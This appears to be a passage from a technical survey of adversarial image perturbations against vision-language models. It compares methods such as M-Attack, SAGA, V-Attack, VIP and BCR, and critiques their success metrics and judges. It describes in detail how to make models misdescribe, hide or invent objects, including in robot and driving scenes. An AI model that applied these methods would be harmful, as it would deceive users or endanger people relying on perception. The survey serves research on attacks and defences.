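The goal can also be a second image that shows what the caption describes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, 2025) use such an image in M-Attack because earlier work had found that matching two images transfers better than matching an image with text.

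### Why random crops transfer better

At each of 300 steps, M-Attack takes a random crop covering 50% to 100% of the altered image and enlarges it to full size. It does the same with the target image, compares the two crops using three CLIP encoders, and changes the pixels inside the first crop to raise the average similarity.

Matching whole images instead gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial models, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A whole-image match has to work for only one view, so the perturbation can depend on exactly how its pixels line up with the surrogates' patches. Cropping changes the position and scale at every step, which favours patterns that work in many views. The Everywhere attack described earlier uses a similar idea when it makes separate blocks of an image produce the wrong class on their own.

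Cropping the target image made little difference, but most attacks failed when the altered image wasn't cropped. Rotating or shifting the altered image also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not. Crop size also mattered in a test on 100 images.

| Share of the image in each crop | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 57% | 63% | 0% |
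| 10% to 90% | 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 50% to 90% | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| 50% to 100% | 95% | 78% | 26% |

These rates leniently count an attack as successful if a language-model judge scores the similarity of two descriptions above 0.3. In a larger test with 1,000 images, raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 86.8% to 61.4%.

Large random crops also include the middle of the picture far more often than the corners. A square crop with half the image's area is 71% as wide as the image, so it always covers the central 41% of the width and height. M-Attack therefore already emphasises the centre in a crude way, regardless of the picture's content.

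### Matching parts of two images

FOA-Attack, from Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, keeps M-Attack's crops but also compares the features of individual patches. It groups each image's patch features into a few clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. It then looks for the cheapest way to pair the altered image's centres $X_a$ with the target image's centres $Y_b$:

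$$L_{local}=\min_{\pi}\sum_{a,b}\pi_{ab}\left(1-\cos(X_a,Y_b)\right),$$

where $\pi_{ab}$ is the share of the matching assigned to each pair. Suppose each image has two centres. If pairing first with first and second with second costs 0.1 and 0.2, while the crossed pairs cost 0.8 and 0.7, the first arrangement is cheaper, and the attack then tries to lower its cost further. Like the Gram matrix in style transfer, this loss does not compare positions. A cluster of zebra-like features can match the target wherever it appears in the altered image.

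FOA-Attack also gives more weight to surrogates whose loss is falling slowly. With two surrogates, if one loss has just fallen by 10% and the other hasn't changed, their weights are 0.95 and 1.05.

With the stricter threshold of 0.5 and 1,000 images, FOA-Attack succeeded on 75.1% of images with GPT-4o and 11.9% with Claude 3.5, compared with 60.3% and 6.0% for M-Attack. But FOA-Attack starts with three clusters and tries again with five if the first attempt fails. In a test on 100 images with GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 73%. FOA-Attack succeeded on 76% with three clusters alone and 81% with the second attempt. More than half of its advantage in that test therefore came from the second attempt, which roughly doubled the running time.

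A drawback of random crops is that successive updates can push the same pixels in almost unrelated directions, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They compared the gradients that two overlapping crops gave for the same pixels and found that the cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the crops' combined area. In a vision transformer, moving the crop slightly changes which pixels share a patch.

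Their method, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. It also uses extra target images, a running average of past gradients, and a different set of surrogates. The table compares the three methods on recent models, using M-Attack's evaluation protocol and 100 image pairs.

| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 44% | 60% |
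| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 45% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 87% | 97% |

Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack did much worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-4o, but much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5.

### SAGA's ten stages

The Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack (SAGA) takes crops from regions chosen by an attention map rather than from anywhere in the image. In *When and Where to Attack?*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) first tested whether such a map shows where an attack is effective. They combined ten images with five captions, took 20 random crops for each pair, and made one update inside each crop. In most layers of the three open models they examined, updates in crops with more attention tended to change the similarity to the caption more.

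SAGA then works as follows:

1. It asks an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to describe the original image. While the model writes, the attack records the cross-modal attention from the content words to the image patches at layer 29, where the link with sensitivity was strongest. It averages this over words and attention heads to get one map.
2. It uses the map to pick rectangular regions, called hotspots, in ten stages. Hotspots cover 10% of the image in the first stage, 20% in the second, and so on up to the whole image. Each stage has up to three, chosen for high attention and, where possible, little overlap.
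3. It divides the 300 updates among the hotspots in order, so each of 30 hotspots would get ten. Each update uses a random crop covering 50% to 90% of the current hotspot and raises the similarity between that crop and the chosen caption on three CLIP surrogates.

The 30% overlap limit cannot hold in the later stages, because two rectangles that each cover 70% of the image must share at least 40% of it. SAGA then accepts overlapping hotspots. By the end it may have changed pixels almost anywhere, so the earlier argument that a mask can only weaken the best attack does not apply to its final perturbation.

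Each pixel has its own perturbation limit, so changing the lawn does not reduce how much the attack can change the dog. This is at odds with Kwak and colleagues' description of the order as a way to ration the perturbation budget. The attack does have to divide up its 300 updates, though, and an early change in an unhelpful direction may take several later updates to reverse.

SAGA chooses which region to perturb at each step, but it does not target a particular object for the model to misidentify. Its attention map shows which parts of the original image draw attention and does not depend on the chosen caption. An attack that changes the description from a dog on a lawn to zebras at a zoo has replaced the description of the whole image. An attack on one named object would also have to leave the rest of the description intact.

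### Where a hotspot's lost attention goes

Because attention weights add up to one, any attention that a hotspot loses must go elsewhere. To see where, write the weight of patch $i$ as

$$a_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

where $z_i$ is the patch's score before the softmax. Suppose the attack changes only the scores inside the hotspot. The sum then changes from $Z$ to $Z'$, but a patch $j$ outside the hotspot keeps its score, so its new weight is

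$$a'_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{Z'}=a_j\,\frac{Z}{Z'}.$$

The factor $Z/Z'$ is the same for every patch outside the hotspot. If the hotspot's total goes from $m$ to $m'$, the total outside it goes from $1-m$ to $1-m'$. This gives

$$\frac{Z}{Z'}=\frac{1-m'}{1-m},\qquad a'_j-a_j=a_j\,\frac{m-m'}{1-m}.$$

Each outside patch therefore gains in proportion to the attention it already had. If a hotspot falls from 0.4 to 0.2 of the total, the attention on every outside patch is multiplied by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. A patch at 0.03 gains 0.01, while one at 0.003 gains 0.001. Because the factor is the same for all of them, the original map still gives the right order for the remaining regions under this approximation.

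Treating the scores outside the hotspot as fixed is an approximation. They also move, because changes to the image can alter both the patches' keys and the queries of the words the model is generating.

Kwak and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 images by attacking the top 10% of patches. Their published averages imply that this region's share of the attention fell from about 0.39 to 0.20, close to the example above. The formula then predicts a rise of about 32% everywhere else. Average attention rose by 43% in the next-ranked 10% of patches, more than predicted, and by 27% in the remaining 80%. The remaining 80% still took in about three times as much attention in total because they cover a much larger area.

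Across regions, the correlation between attention before the attack and the change in attention was 0.409, so earlier attention accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the changes. The correlation was close to zero when the attack hit random regions away from the hotspot. The derivation gives a reason for SAGA's order but does not predict a model's attention closely, which Kwak and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

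### Results on fourteen models

The main comparison covers seven closed and seven open vision-language models, using 1,000 pairs of one image and one chosen caption, with a success threshold of 0.5. SAGA succeeded on 35% of images against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 25% for the best competing method, but on only 12% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. The table gives SAGA's success rates on five of the models according to the original judge, gpt-oss-20b. It also compares SAGA with the better of M-Attack and FOA-Attack according to two other judges.

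| Target model | SAGA, original judge | Best rival, Claude judge | SAGA, Claude judge | Best rival, Gemini judge | SAGA, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 19.7% | 26.3% | 26.7% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 28.1% | 38.5% | 34.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 19.8% | 23.4% | 25.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63% | 40.8% | 45.8% | 48.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 25.6% | 26.3% | 31.4% | 32.4% |

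SAGA ranks first with both additional judges, but its lead ranges from about 13 points on Grok 4 Fast to less than one on Llama 4 Maverick. On Llama 4 Maverick, FOA-Attack does slightly better when success depends on matching keywords from the caption. The comparison does not include M-Attack-V2.

SAGA's perturbations were also somewhat fainter than those of the attacks it was compared with. The first version of the study reports an average change of about 7 brightness steps per pixel for SAGA and 8 for M-Attack and FOA-Attack, with a limit of 16 for all three. In the revised version, SAGA scores best on every automatic measure of image quality, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.78 to the original image. Pixels that enter the hotspots late receive fewer updates, which probably explains part of the difference.

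SAGA also makes models less accurate at answering questions about the picture. On 100 questions, it lowered the average accuracy of four models from 71.3% to 44.3%, while M-Attack lowered it to 46.9%. The chosen caption displaced information that the models needed for other tasks.

### How much the regions and their order matter

The comparison with M-Attack and FOA-Attack does not isolate the effect of the attention map, because SAGA also uses growing regions and matches a caption instead of an image. To test the map, Kwak and colleagues kept the staged schedule and changed only the location of the regions.

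| Regions attacked | Success on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success on Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| High attention | 49% | 47% |
| Random | 47.2% | 45% |
| Low attention | 46.2% | 43% |

The differences are in the expected direction but small. Even with all 1,000 images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. In the first version of the study, M-Attack reached 36% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so SAGA kept most of its advantage on that model even when it attacked the regions with the least attention. Most of the gain there must come from parts of the method other than choosing regions by attention.

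The order of the regions had a larger effect on average. In another test, every version used the same hotspots and number of updates. SAGA's order succeeded on 49% of images across four models, compared with 40% in reverse order, 41% in random order and 43% when the attack moved to the next hotspot after every update. The gap was largest on Qwen3-VL-235B, where SAGA's order succeeded on 63% of images and the others on 46% to 51%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reverse and cycling orders did as well as SAGA's.

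SAGA moves from high-attention regions to low-attention ones, but also from small regions to large ones. The target model receives the full image, so finishing with large regions may help regardless of where the small ones were. A test with regions of equal size would separate the effect of attention from the effect of size.

Updating the map during the attack helped very little. Making a new map at each stage averaged 48% across nine models, compared with 47% for the fixed map, and took 324 seconds per image instead of 81. This could be because the original ranking stays useful or because the exact choice of regions matters little.

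### Using one model's map against another

SAGA uses a map from one open model to attack models that may attend to different places. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found little agreement between such maps. They took the top 20% of patches from two models' maps and divided the number of shared patches by the number that appeared in either selection. The average for the vision-language model LLaVA and a large CLIP encoder was 0.112, while two random selections would score about 0.11. A map that showed which patches matched the image's caption agreed better with LLaVA, at 0.223.

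SAGA's map is also tied to a description, which may help it transfer. The choice of model used to produce the map has only a modest effect. Against LLaVA-1.5-7B, maps from LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B gave success rates of 69%, 71% and 67%. In tests on closed models, averaging the three models' maps did not improve on Qwen3-VL-8B's map alone. The choice of layer matters somewhat more. Replacing layer 29 with layer 4, where attention tracked sensitivity less closely, lowered success by 5 points on both models tested.

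Zhang and colleagues instead use their caption-based map to set how much each pixel can change in an untargeted attack, which only has to make the model's description wrong. With an average limit of 8 brightness steps, every pixel gets 1.6, and the rest is divided in proportion to brightness on the map. A pixel three times as bright on the map as the average can change by 20.8 steps. The attack succeeded on 81.7% of images with GPT-5.4, compared with 63.7% for the best competing attack. That attack could not change any pixel by more than 8 steps, so part of the gain may come from the higher limits in the areas that matter most.

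## Changing or hiding one object in a model's description

Unlike M-Attack and SAGA, a local attack is meant to change only one object in the model's description, for example from a dog to a cat. Researchers have tried both replacing the object with another and hiding it.

### Patch features and value features

Attacks on vision-language models often target patch features, the vectors the vision encoder produces for each image patch. In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that these features give poor control over a single object because self-attention has already mixed information from the rest of the image into each one.

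Suppose a dog patch has the value vector (1, 0) and a lawn patch has (0, 1). If the dog patch's self-attention weights are 0.4 for itself and 0.6 for the lawn, the result is (0.4, 0.6), which contains more lawn than dog. The encoder then adds this result to the dog patch's earlier vector, which preserves some of the information about the dog. Because an attack that pushes the mixed vector towards "cat" also disturbs information about the lawn, V-Attack targets the value vectors before the layer mixes them.

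V-Attack uses value vectors from the last layer of the encoder, which already contain some mixing from earlier layers, so the case for using them depends on measurements. In a CLIP encoder, Nie and colleagues found that a few channels dominated the patch features and were also strong in the vector that summarises the whole image. The value features were more even across channels and matched text better. In an example with a dog and a horse, the highest cosine similarity for value features was 0.28 with "dog" and 0.33 with "horse", compared with 0.22 and 0.25 for patch features.

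### How V-Attack selects and changes an object

The attacker supplies the name of the object, such as "dog", and the name of its replacement, such as "cat". V-Attack uses three CLIP models as surrogates and runs for 200 steps. Each step takes a random crop covering 75% to 100% of the image and does the following for each surrogate:

1. It extracts the value features and passes them through one extra round of self-attention, in which they serve as queries, keys and values. This mixes the patches again, but mainly those with similar content.
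2. It computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between each patch's resulting vector and the word "dog". It keeps the patches above a threshold halfway between the highest and lowest similarity:

$$\tau=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_i s_i+\min_i s_i\right).$$

3. For the patches it has kept, it computes

$$L=\sum_{i:\,s_i>\tau}\left[s_i(\text{cat})-s_i(\text{dog})\right].$$

The attack adds up $L$ over the surrogates and changes the pixels to increase the total.

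Suppose five patches have similarities to "dog" of 0.28, 0.24, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. The threshold is 0.18, so the attack keeps the first two. If the first patch has a similarity of 0.15 to "cat", it contributes −0.13 to the loss. Raising its "cat" similarity to 0.30 and lowering its "dog" similarity to 0.12 would change its contribution to +0.18.

The method selects features, but it can change pixels anywhere in the image within an ordinary $L_\infty$ budget. The loss has no term that protects the other patches. In a photograph of two dogs, both would probably pass the threshold, so the attacker could not easily target only one.

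The attack also selects patches again at every step, so it may drift away from the object. If the similarities of the first two patches in the example fall to 0.06 and 0.05, the highest similarity becomes 0.12 and the threshold drops to 0.085. The attack then selects the third and fourth patches, which may show only lawn.

### What V-Attack's scores measure

Nie and colleagues tested V-Attack on 300 COCO photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps. GPT-4o picked a prominent object in each picture, chose a replacement, and wrote three questions about the object without naming it. It also scored the attacked models' captions and answers. A response gets 1 if it mentions only the replacement, 0 if it mentions only the original object, and 0.5 otherwise.

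| Target model | Captions, M-Attack | Captions, V-Attack | Questions, M-Attack | Questions, V-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.370 | 0.504 | 0.363 | 0.453 |
| InternVL | 0.405 | 0.536 | 0.409 | 0.555 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.483 | 0.560 | 0.398 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.668 | 0.475 | 0.597 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.567 | 0.411 | 0.560 |

The paper's headline improvement of 36% matches the question-answering scores. For captions, the improvement is 26%.

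Nie and colleagues call these averages attack success rates, but the half marks make them hard to interpret. An average of 0.57 over 100 pictures could come from 57 full successes and 43 failures, or from 14 full successes and 86 responses that mention neither object. In one of their scoring examples, the attacker wanted to turn an elephant into a rhinoceros. The model answered all three questions with "dinosaur" and got 0.5 for each. An attack that only made pictures unrecognisable could therefore score almost as well as V-Attack.

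The scores also don't cover the rest of the picture. In one example, the attacker wanted to make the model describe bananas as apples. The model described a cut apple with a small insect inside, and the caption still got full marks. Other examples look more precise, such as a GPT-4o caption that places the false apple beside a black office telephone, but the study does not measure how often captions describe the surroundings correctly.

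V-Attack did better on every model tested than a version of it that acts on patch features instead of value features but keeps the same surrogates, crops and selection step. This is a better test of value features than comparing V-Attack with M-Attack, which works on the whole image and so differs in more than the features used.

V-Attack's selection step mattered more than its extra round of self-attention. On DeepSeek-VL, removing selection lowered the question-answering score from 0.636 to 0.463, while removing the extra self-attention lowered it to 0.521. The selection step changes the objective but still lets the attack alter every pixel, so this result is consistent with the earlier argument about masks.

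V-Attack was less effective on Claude 4 than on GPT-5, scoring 0.263 for captions and 0.217 for questions, compared with 0.534 and 0.405. These are 2025 models, and the low Claude scores may not hold for newer ones.

### Adding the new object and removing the old one

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) use a stricter test. The model must name the new object as the main one, confirm that it is present, and deny that the original is there. They ask each question in a separate conversation so that one answer cannot influence another.

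Their white-box attack is meant to replace the whole picture by matching each visual feature to the one at the same position in a target image. With changes limited to 4 brightness steps, Qwen3-VL confirmed the new object in 80.6% of 469 image pairs, but the attack passed the full test in 38.2%. Many of the other responses mixed the two pictures.

An adapted version of another attack, PA-Attack, had the opposite problem. As its limit rose from 4 to 16 steps, the share of images where the model's answer was that the original object was absent grew from 7.5% to 31%. The new object appeared in the model's answer for only about 0.5% of images. Removing one object does not insert another, which is a reason for V-Attack's loss to include both words.

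Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the model described the target image's tabby cat lying on the original image's sunlit stone steps, although the attack had tried to replace the steps too. An incomplete attack on the whole image can therefore produce a description that keeps the original background, so V-Attack's example captions are weak evidence that its effects are local.

### Checking the answer to an unrelated question

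Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested directly for side effects in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*. Their attack acts on the Q-Former, a component between the vision encoder and the language model in some vision-language models. Each of its 32 learned queries uses attention to gather information from the image patches and produces an output vector. These vectors tend to capture different aspects of the picture.

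The basic attack, IPGA, pushes these outputs towards a false statement, for example that a person's coat is blue. A second version, IPGA-R, also tries to protect everything else. At each step it finds the three outputs most similar to the false statement and penalises changes to the other 29:

$$L_{res}=\sum_{i\in\text{other }29}\left\lVert q_i^{adv}-q_i^{clean}\right\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $q_i^{clean}$ and $q_i^{adv}$ are the outputs before and after the attack. If one of the 29 outputs changes from (1, 2) to (1, 4), it adds 4 to the penalty.

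For each test image, Cao and colleagues chose a question to attack and an unrelated question about another part of the picture. They kept the 1,065 cases in which all five models had answered both questions correctly before the attack. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. The table compares IPGA-R with Chain-of-Attack (CoA), which acts on the whole image. All figures are percentages of cases.

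| Target model | Chosen false answer, CoA | Chosen false answer, IPGA-R | Unrelated answer correct, CoA | Unrelated answer correct, IPGA | Unrelated answer correct, IPGA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.8 | 85.8 | 70.1 | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 74.2 |
| LLaVA | 61.2 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.6 | 52.4 | 74.0 | 82.3 | 83.4 |

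The penalty raised accuracy on the unrelated questions by 1.2 to 5.5 points over IPGA. The gains were largest on the first three models, which contain a Q-Former. IPGA-R still made 14% to 26% of the unrelated answers wrong, all of which had been correct before the attack. The test included only one unrelated question per picture, so it could miss other damage.

An attacker who wants a local effect needs both outcomes on the same image, but the study reports the two rates separately. On BLIP-2, both must have occurred in between 68.5% (83.3 + 85.2 − 100) and 83.3% of cases. On LLaVA-NeXT, the range is 35.8% to 52.4%.

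In these tests, the surrogate used the same vision encoder as the model under attack, which gave the attacker a considerable advantage. The attack succeeded much less often on commercial models, with rates of 16.6% on GPT-4 and 8.2% on Gemini 2.5. Those models still answered about 93% of the unrelated questions correctly, but a weak attack would probably leave most answers unchanged anyway.

### Removing or adding an object in a robot's view

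Local attacks may be more dangerous than whole-image ones when a vision-language model controls a machine. If a robot's instructions mention a cup on a table and an attack replaces the entire scene, the model may report an error and do nothing. If the attack hides only the cup, the model may produce a plausible but mistaken plan.

*ADVEDM* (2025) presents one attack that removes an object and another that adds one. The removal attack finds the patches that match the object's name, much as V-Attack does. It then pushes their features towards those of a copy of the image with these patches blacked out. For the remaining patches, it keeps the product of self-attention weights and patch features close to its original value. The addition attack copies features from a picture of the new object into a background area chosen by the attacker.

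On 1,000 COCO images and five models, the removal attack succeeded 76.8% of the time, and the models' descriptions preserved 66.7% of the other objects. The version that adds an object succeeded 70.2% of the time, with 71.6% of the other objects preserved. Three whole-image attacks succeeded 74% to 85% of the time but preserved only 11% to 19% of the other objects. All of these attacks had access to the target model's image and text encoders.

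The difference was clearer in 100 driving scenes, where an attack succeeded only if it produced the wrong driving decision that would follow from the missing or added object. The removal attack succeeded 74.5% of the time, compared with 15% to 17% for the whole-image attacks.

### How VIP hides a region

VIP, the method by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, hides whatever is inside a chosen box. It minimises

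$$L=\sum_{l=1}^{L_{max}}\sum_h\left(\sum_i\sum_{j\in R}A^{(l,h)}_{ij}+\lambda_v\sum_{j\in R}\left\lVert V^{(l,h)}_j\right\rVert_2\right).$$

Here $R$ is the set of patches in the box, $A_{ij}$ is the self-attention weight from patch $i$ to patch $j$, and $V_j$ is the value vector of patch $j$. The sums run over the first $L_{max}$ layers of the vision encoder and all their heads.

The two terms reinforce each other because a patch's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value vector. If a patch in the box has a weight of 0.4 and a value vector of length 10, it contributes a vector of length 4. Lowering the weight to 0.1 and the length to 2 reduces the contribution to 0.2. The value term is useful because a softmax never makes a weight exactly zero.

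The method works only in layers where each vector still mainly represents its own patch. In BLIP-2's encoder, patches attended mostly to themselves and their neighbours until about layer 24, and later layers mixed information more widely. BLIP-2 still detected 6.1% of the hidden objects when the loss covered 24 layers and 65.4% when it covered 32. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues used 24 layers for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP but only the first layer for LLaVA.

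The researchers tested VIP on 1,000 ImageNet images by hiding the labelled object in each and asking each model whether the object was in the picture. The models had detected every object before the attack. The table shows how often they still did afterwards.

| Model | Attention term only | Value term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.0% | 58.3% | 1.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.6% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
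| BLIP-2 | 14.1% | 10.7% | 6.1% |

The claim that VIP cuts detection by up to 98% comes from the 1.7% result for LLaVA. On InstructBLIP, the value term accounts for almost all of the effect.

These tests did not limit how much a pixel could change, and the perturbation was visible in flat areas of some pictures. Structural similarity to the original was 0.77 for LLaVA, 0.86 for InstructBLIP and 0.89 for BLIP-2. With a limit of 20 brightness steps, BLIP-2 still detected 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%.

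The boxes also covered about 62% of the image on average, so VIP often had to hide most of the picture. Captions from before and after the attack had an average similarity of 0.51 for LLaVA and 0.30 for the other two models, where 1 means the same meaning. Some difference is desirable because the caption should no longer mention the hidden object, but the score doesn't show whether a caption correctly leaves out a hen or replaces it with something else.

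### Protecting private photographs

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues intend VIP as a privacy tool. Someone may want friends to see a photograph without letting an AI system describe everything in it. Blurring or covering part of the picture would hide that part from the friends too, but a perturbation can leave it recognisable to people.

To compute the perturbation, the user needs the vision encoder of the model that will process the photograph. The researchers tested each perturbation on the model it was made for, but someone posting a picture online rarely knows which models will process it.

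*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) introduces CloakDiff, which allows the original image to be recovered exactly, and reports that the method's protection works across different models and prompts. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) makes the adversarial effect depend on the prompt, so private information in an image can be protected while the image stays useful for other questions.

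### Invented objects after concealment

Hiding an object may cause the model to invent another. In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) argue that attacks such as VIP leave a gap in the image features, which the language model fills with something plausible. In one of their examples, VIP hid a person near some pigeons and a park bench, and the model described an abstract painting with a fire hydrant. Blurring or covering an object's pixels can have a similar effect. When they did this to chickens beside a fence, the model reported dogs or cows.

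Their alternative, background-consistent re-encoding (BCR), makes the features of the hidden region resemble those of its surroundings. One loss matches the mean and standard deviation of each feature dimension, the same statistics that Xu and colleagues used to describe style in their attack.

Matching these statistics does not ensure that the region's features resemble the background's. Suppose the background has two patches with features (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the region has two with (0, 2) and (2, 0). Both sets have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, but they have no vector in common. For each patch in the region, BCR therefore also averages the background features, giving more weight to those similar to the patch's, and penalises the patch's distance from that average. For (0, 2), nearly all the weight goes to (2, 2), so the penalty is about 4.

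Another loss keeps the background's features close to their original values, and a smoothness term penalizes speckled noise. Unlike VIP, BCR applies its feature losses to late layers. On InstructBLIP, BCR concealed the object in 91% of cases when it applied these losses to the last layers and in 22% when it applied them to the first layers.

The main comparison uses three measures. Concealment is the share of objects targeted for hiding that disappear from the caption. Preservation is the share of objects in the original caption that remain in the new one. Invention is the share of objects in the new caption that were not in the original and that a separate detector cannot find in the picture.

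| Images and model | Concealment, VIP | Concealment, BCR | Preservation, VIP | Preservation, BCR | Invention, VIP | Invention, BCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, InstructBLIP | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, BLIP-2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, LLaVA | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| COCO, InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
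| COCO, BLIP-2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| COCO, LLaVA | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

BCR does much better on both preservation and invention, but strangely, the two scores add up to exactly 1 in every row except VIP's result for LLaVA on ImageNet. Including the other attacks in the study, they add up to 1 in 23 of 24 results.

Nothing in the definitions requires preservation and invention to add up to 1. If a caption mentions five objects and loses only the hidden one, preservation is 4/5 and invention is 0, so the total is 0.8. The total is 1 if the new caption has as many objects as the old one and the detector finds none of the new ones. That is very unlikely to hold so precisely across different attacks, models and datasets. The two columns may not be independent measurements, so they should not count as separate evidence for BCR.

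The comparison may also put VIP at a disadvantage. Guesmi and Shafique ran the attacks with a limit of 51 brightness steps, while VIP's main tests had no limit. In VIP's own tests on BLIP-2, imposing the same limit lowered caption similarity from 0.30 to 0.18. Unlike VIP, BCR also explicitly protects the background. Adding that protection to VIP would help show how much of the difference comes from filling the gap.

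Their ablation offers some support for the gap explanation, since removing either the statistical loss or the weighted-average loss substantially increased the rate of invented objects. But the full method's rate on InstructBLIP is 0.08 in the ablation and 0.19 in the main results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

BCR can replace an object instead of hiding it. In a coral reef scene, the model described a sea urchin where the hidden object had been. Guesmi and Shafique count this as an improvement over VIP, which made the model describe fireworks, but the caption is still wrong. They acknowledge that repeated yes-or-no questions about the region may reveal information the caption leaves out. This matters for privacy because someone looking for a particular object would probably ask about it directly.

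## Measuring success, damage elsewhere and visibility

An aimed perturbation should change the model's answer about the chosen content, leave its other answers unchanged and usually go unnoticed. Nearly every study measures whether the chosen answer changed, but far fewer check whether the other answers stayed the same. The usual measures of visibility agree poorly with what people see.

### Four criteria for success

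For a classifier, the usual criterion is a changed class. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, define the attack success rate as

$$\frac{\text{number of altered images that the model labels incorrectly}}{\text{number of test images}}.$$

This formula also counts images that the model already got wrong. If a classifier mislabels 22 of 100 unaltered images, an attack that does nothing has a success rate of 22%. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using only images that their target models had classified correctly, but not every study does this.

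*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter criterion for a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. An attack succeeded only if all the human judges agreed that the picture clearly showed one of the two and the model named the other with high confidence. If the model declined to answer, the attack failed.

For a detector, the usual measure is average precision. To compute it, researchers sort the detector's boxes by confidence and go down the list. At each correct box they note what share of the boxes so far are correct. They then average these shares over all the real objects, with zero for any object the detector missed. (Some versions smooth the shares first.)

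Suppose a detector finds the two cars in a picture with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and also reports a false car at 0.3. The average precision is 1. If an attack lowers the second car's confidence to 0.4, the average precision is still 1, because the false box still ranks last. But a braking system that ignores boxes below 0.5 would no longer react to that car. If the attack creates a false box at 0.85, the average precision drops to (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, although the detector still finds both cars as confidently as before. A drop in average precision can therefore mean that the attack hid a real object or created a false one.

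Many studies of vision-language models use another language model as a judge. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the SAGA study, counts an attack as successful when the judge rates the similarity between the model's caption and the chosen caption above 0.5. It instructs the judge to focus on the main subject, ignore fine detail, and lower the score only slightly for extra information that doesn't contradict the other text. A caption that mentions both the chosen zebras and the original dog could therefore pass.

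V-Attack's three-step score also allows half marks. If the attacker wants the model to describe a dog as a cat and it outputs "a fox", the attack is a success under an untargeted criterion, a failure under a targeted one, and earns half a mark on V-Attack's scale.

### One attack with nine success rates

SAGA's results on Grok 4 Fast depend heavily on the criterion for success. The keyword tests in the table count the words from a prepared list that appear in the caption.

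| Criterion | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3, original judge | 76% |
| Similarity above 0.5, original judge | 59% |
| Similarity above 0.7, original judge | 45% |
| Similarity above 0.8, original judge | 27% |
| Similarity above 0.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | 47% |
| Similarity above 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 39% |
| Keywords, loosest test | 90% |
| Keywords, middle test | 78% |
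| Keywords, strictest test | 36% |

The same attack on the same model succeeds between 27% and 90% of the time. Studies usually also differ in their images, target models, perturbation budgets and number of attempts, so a reader cannot rank two attacks by comparing the headline success rates of two papers.

Rankings within one study are more dependable. Averaged over four models, SAGA beat M-Attack 68% to 58% at a threshold of 0.3 and 20% to 14% at 0.8. The size of the advantage still depends on the threshold, however. In relative terms, SAGA's rate is 17% higher than M-Attack's at 0.3 and 43% higher at 0.8.

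### How reliable language-model judges are

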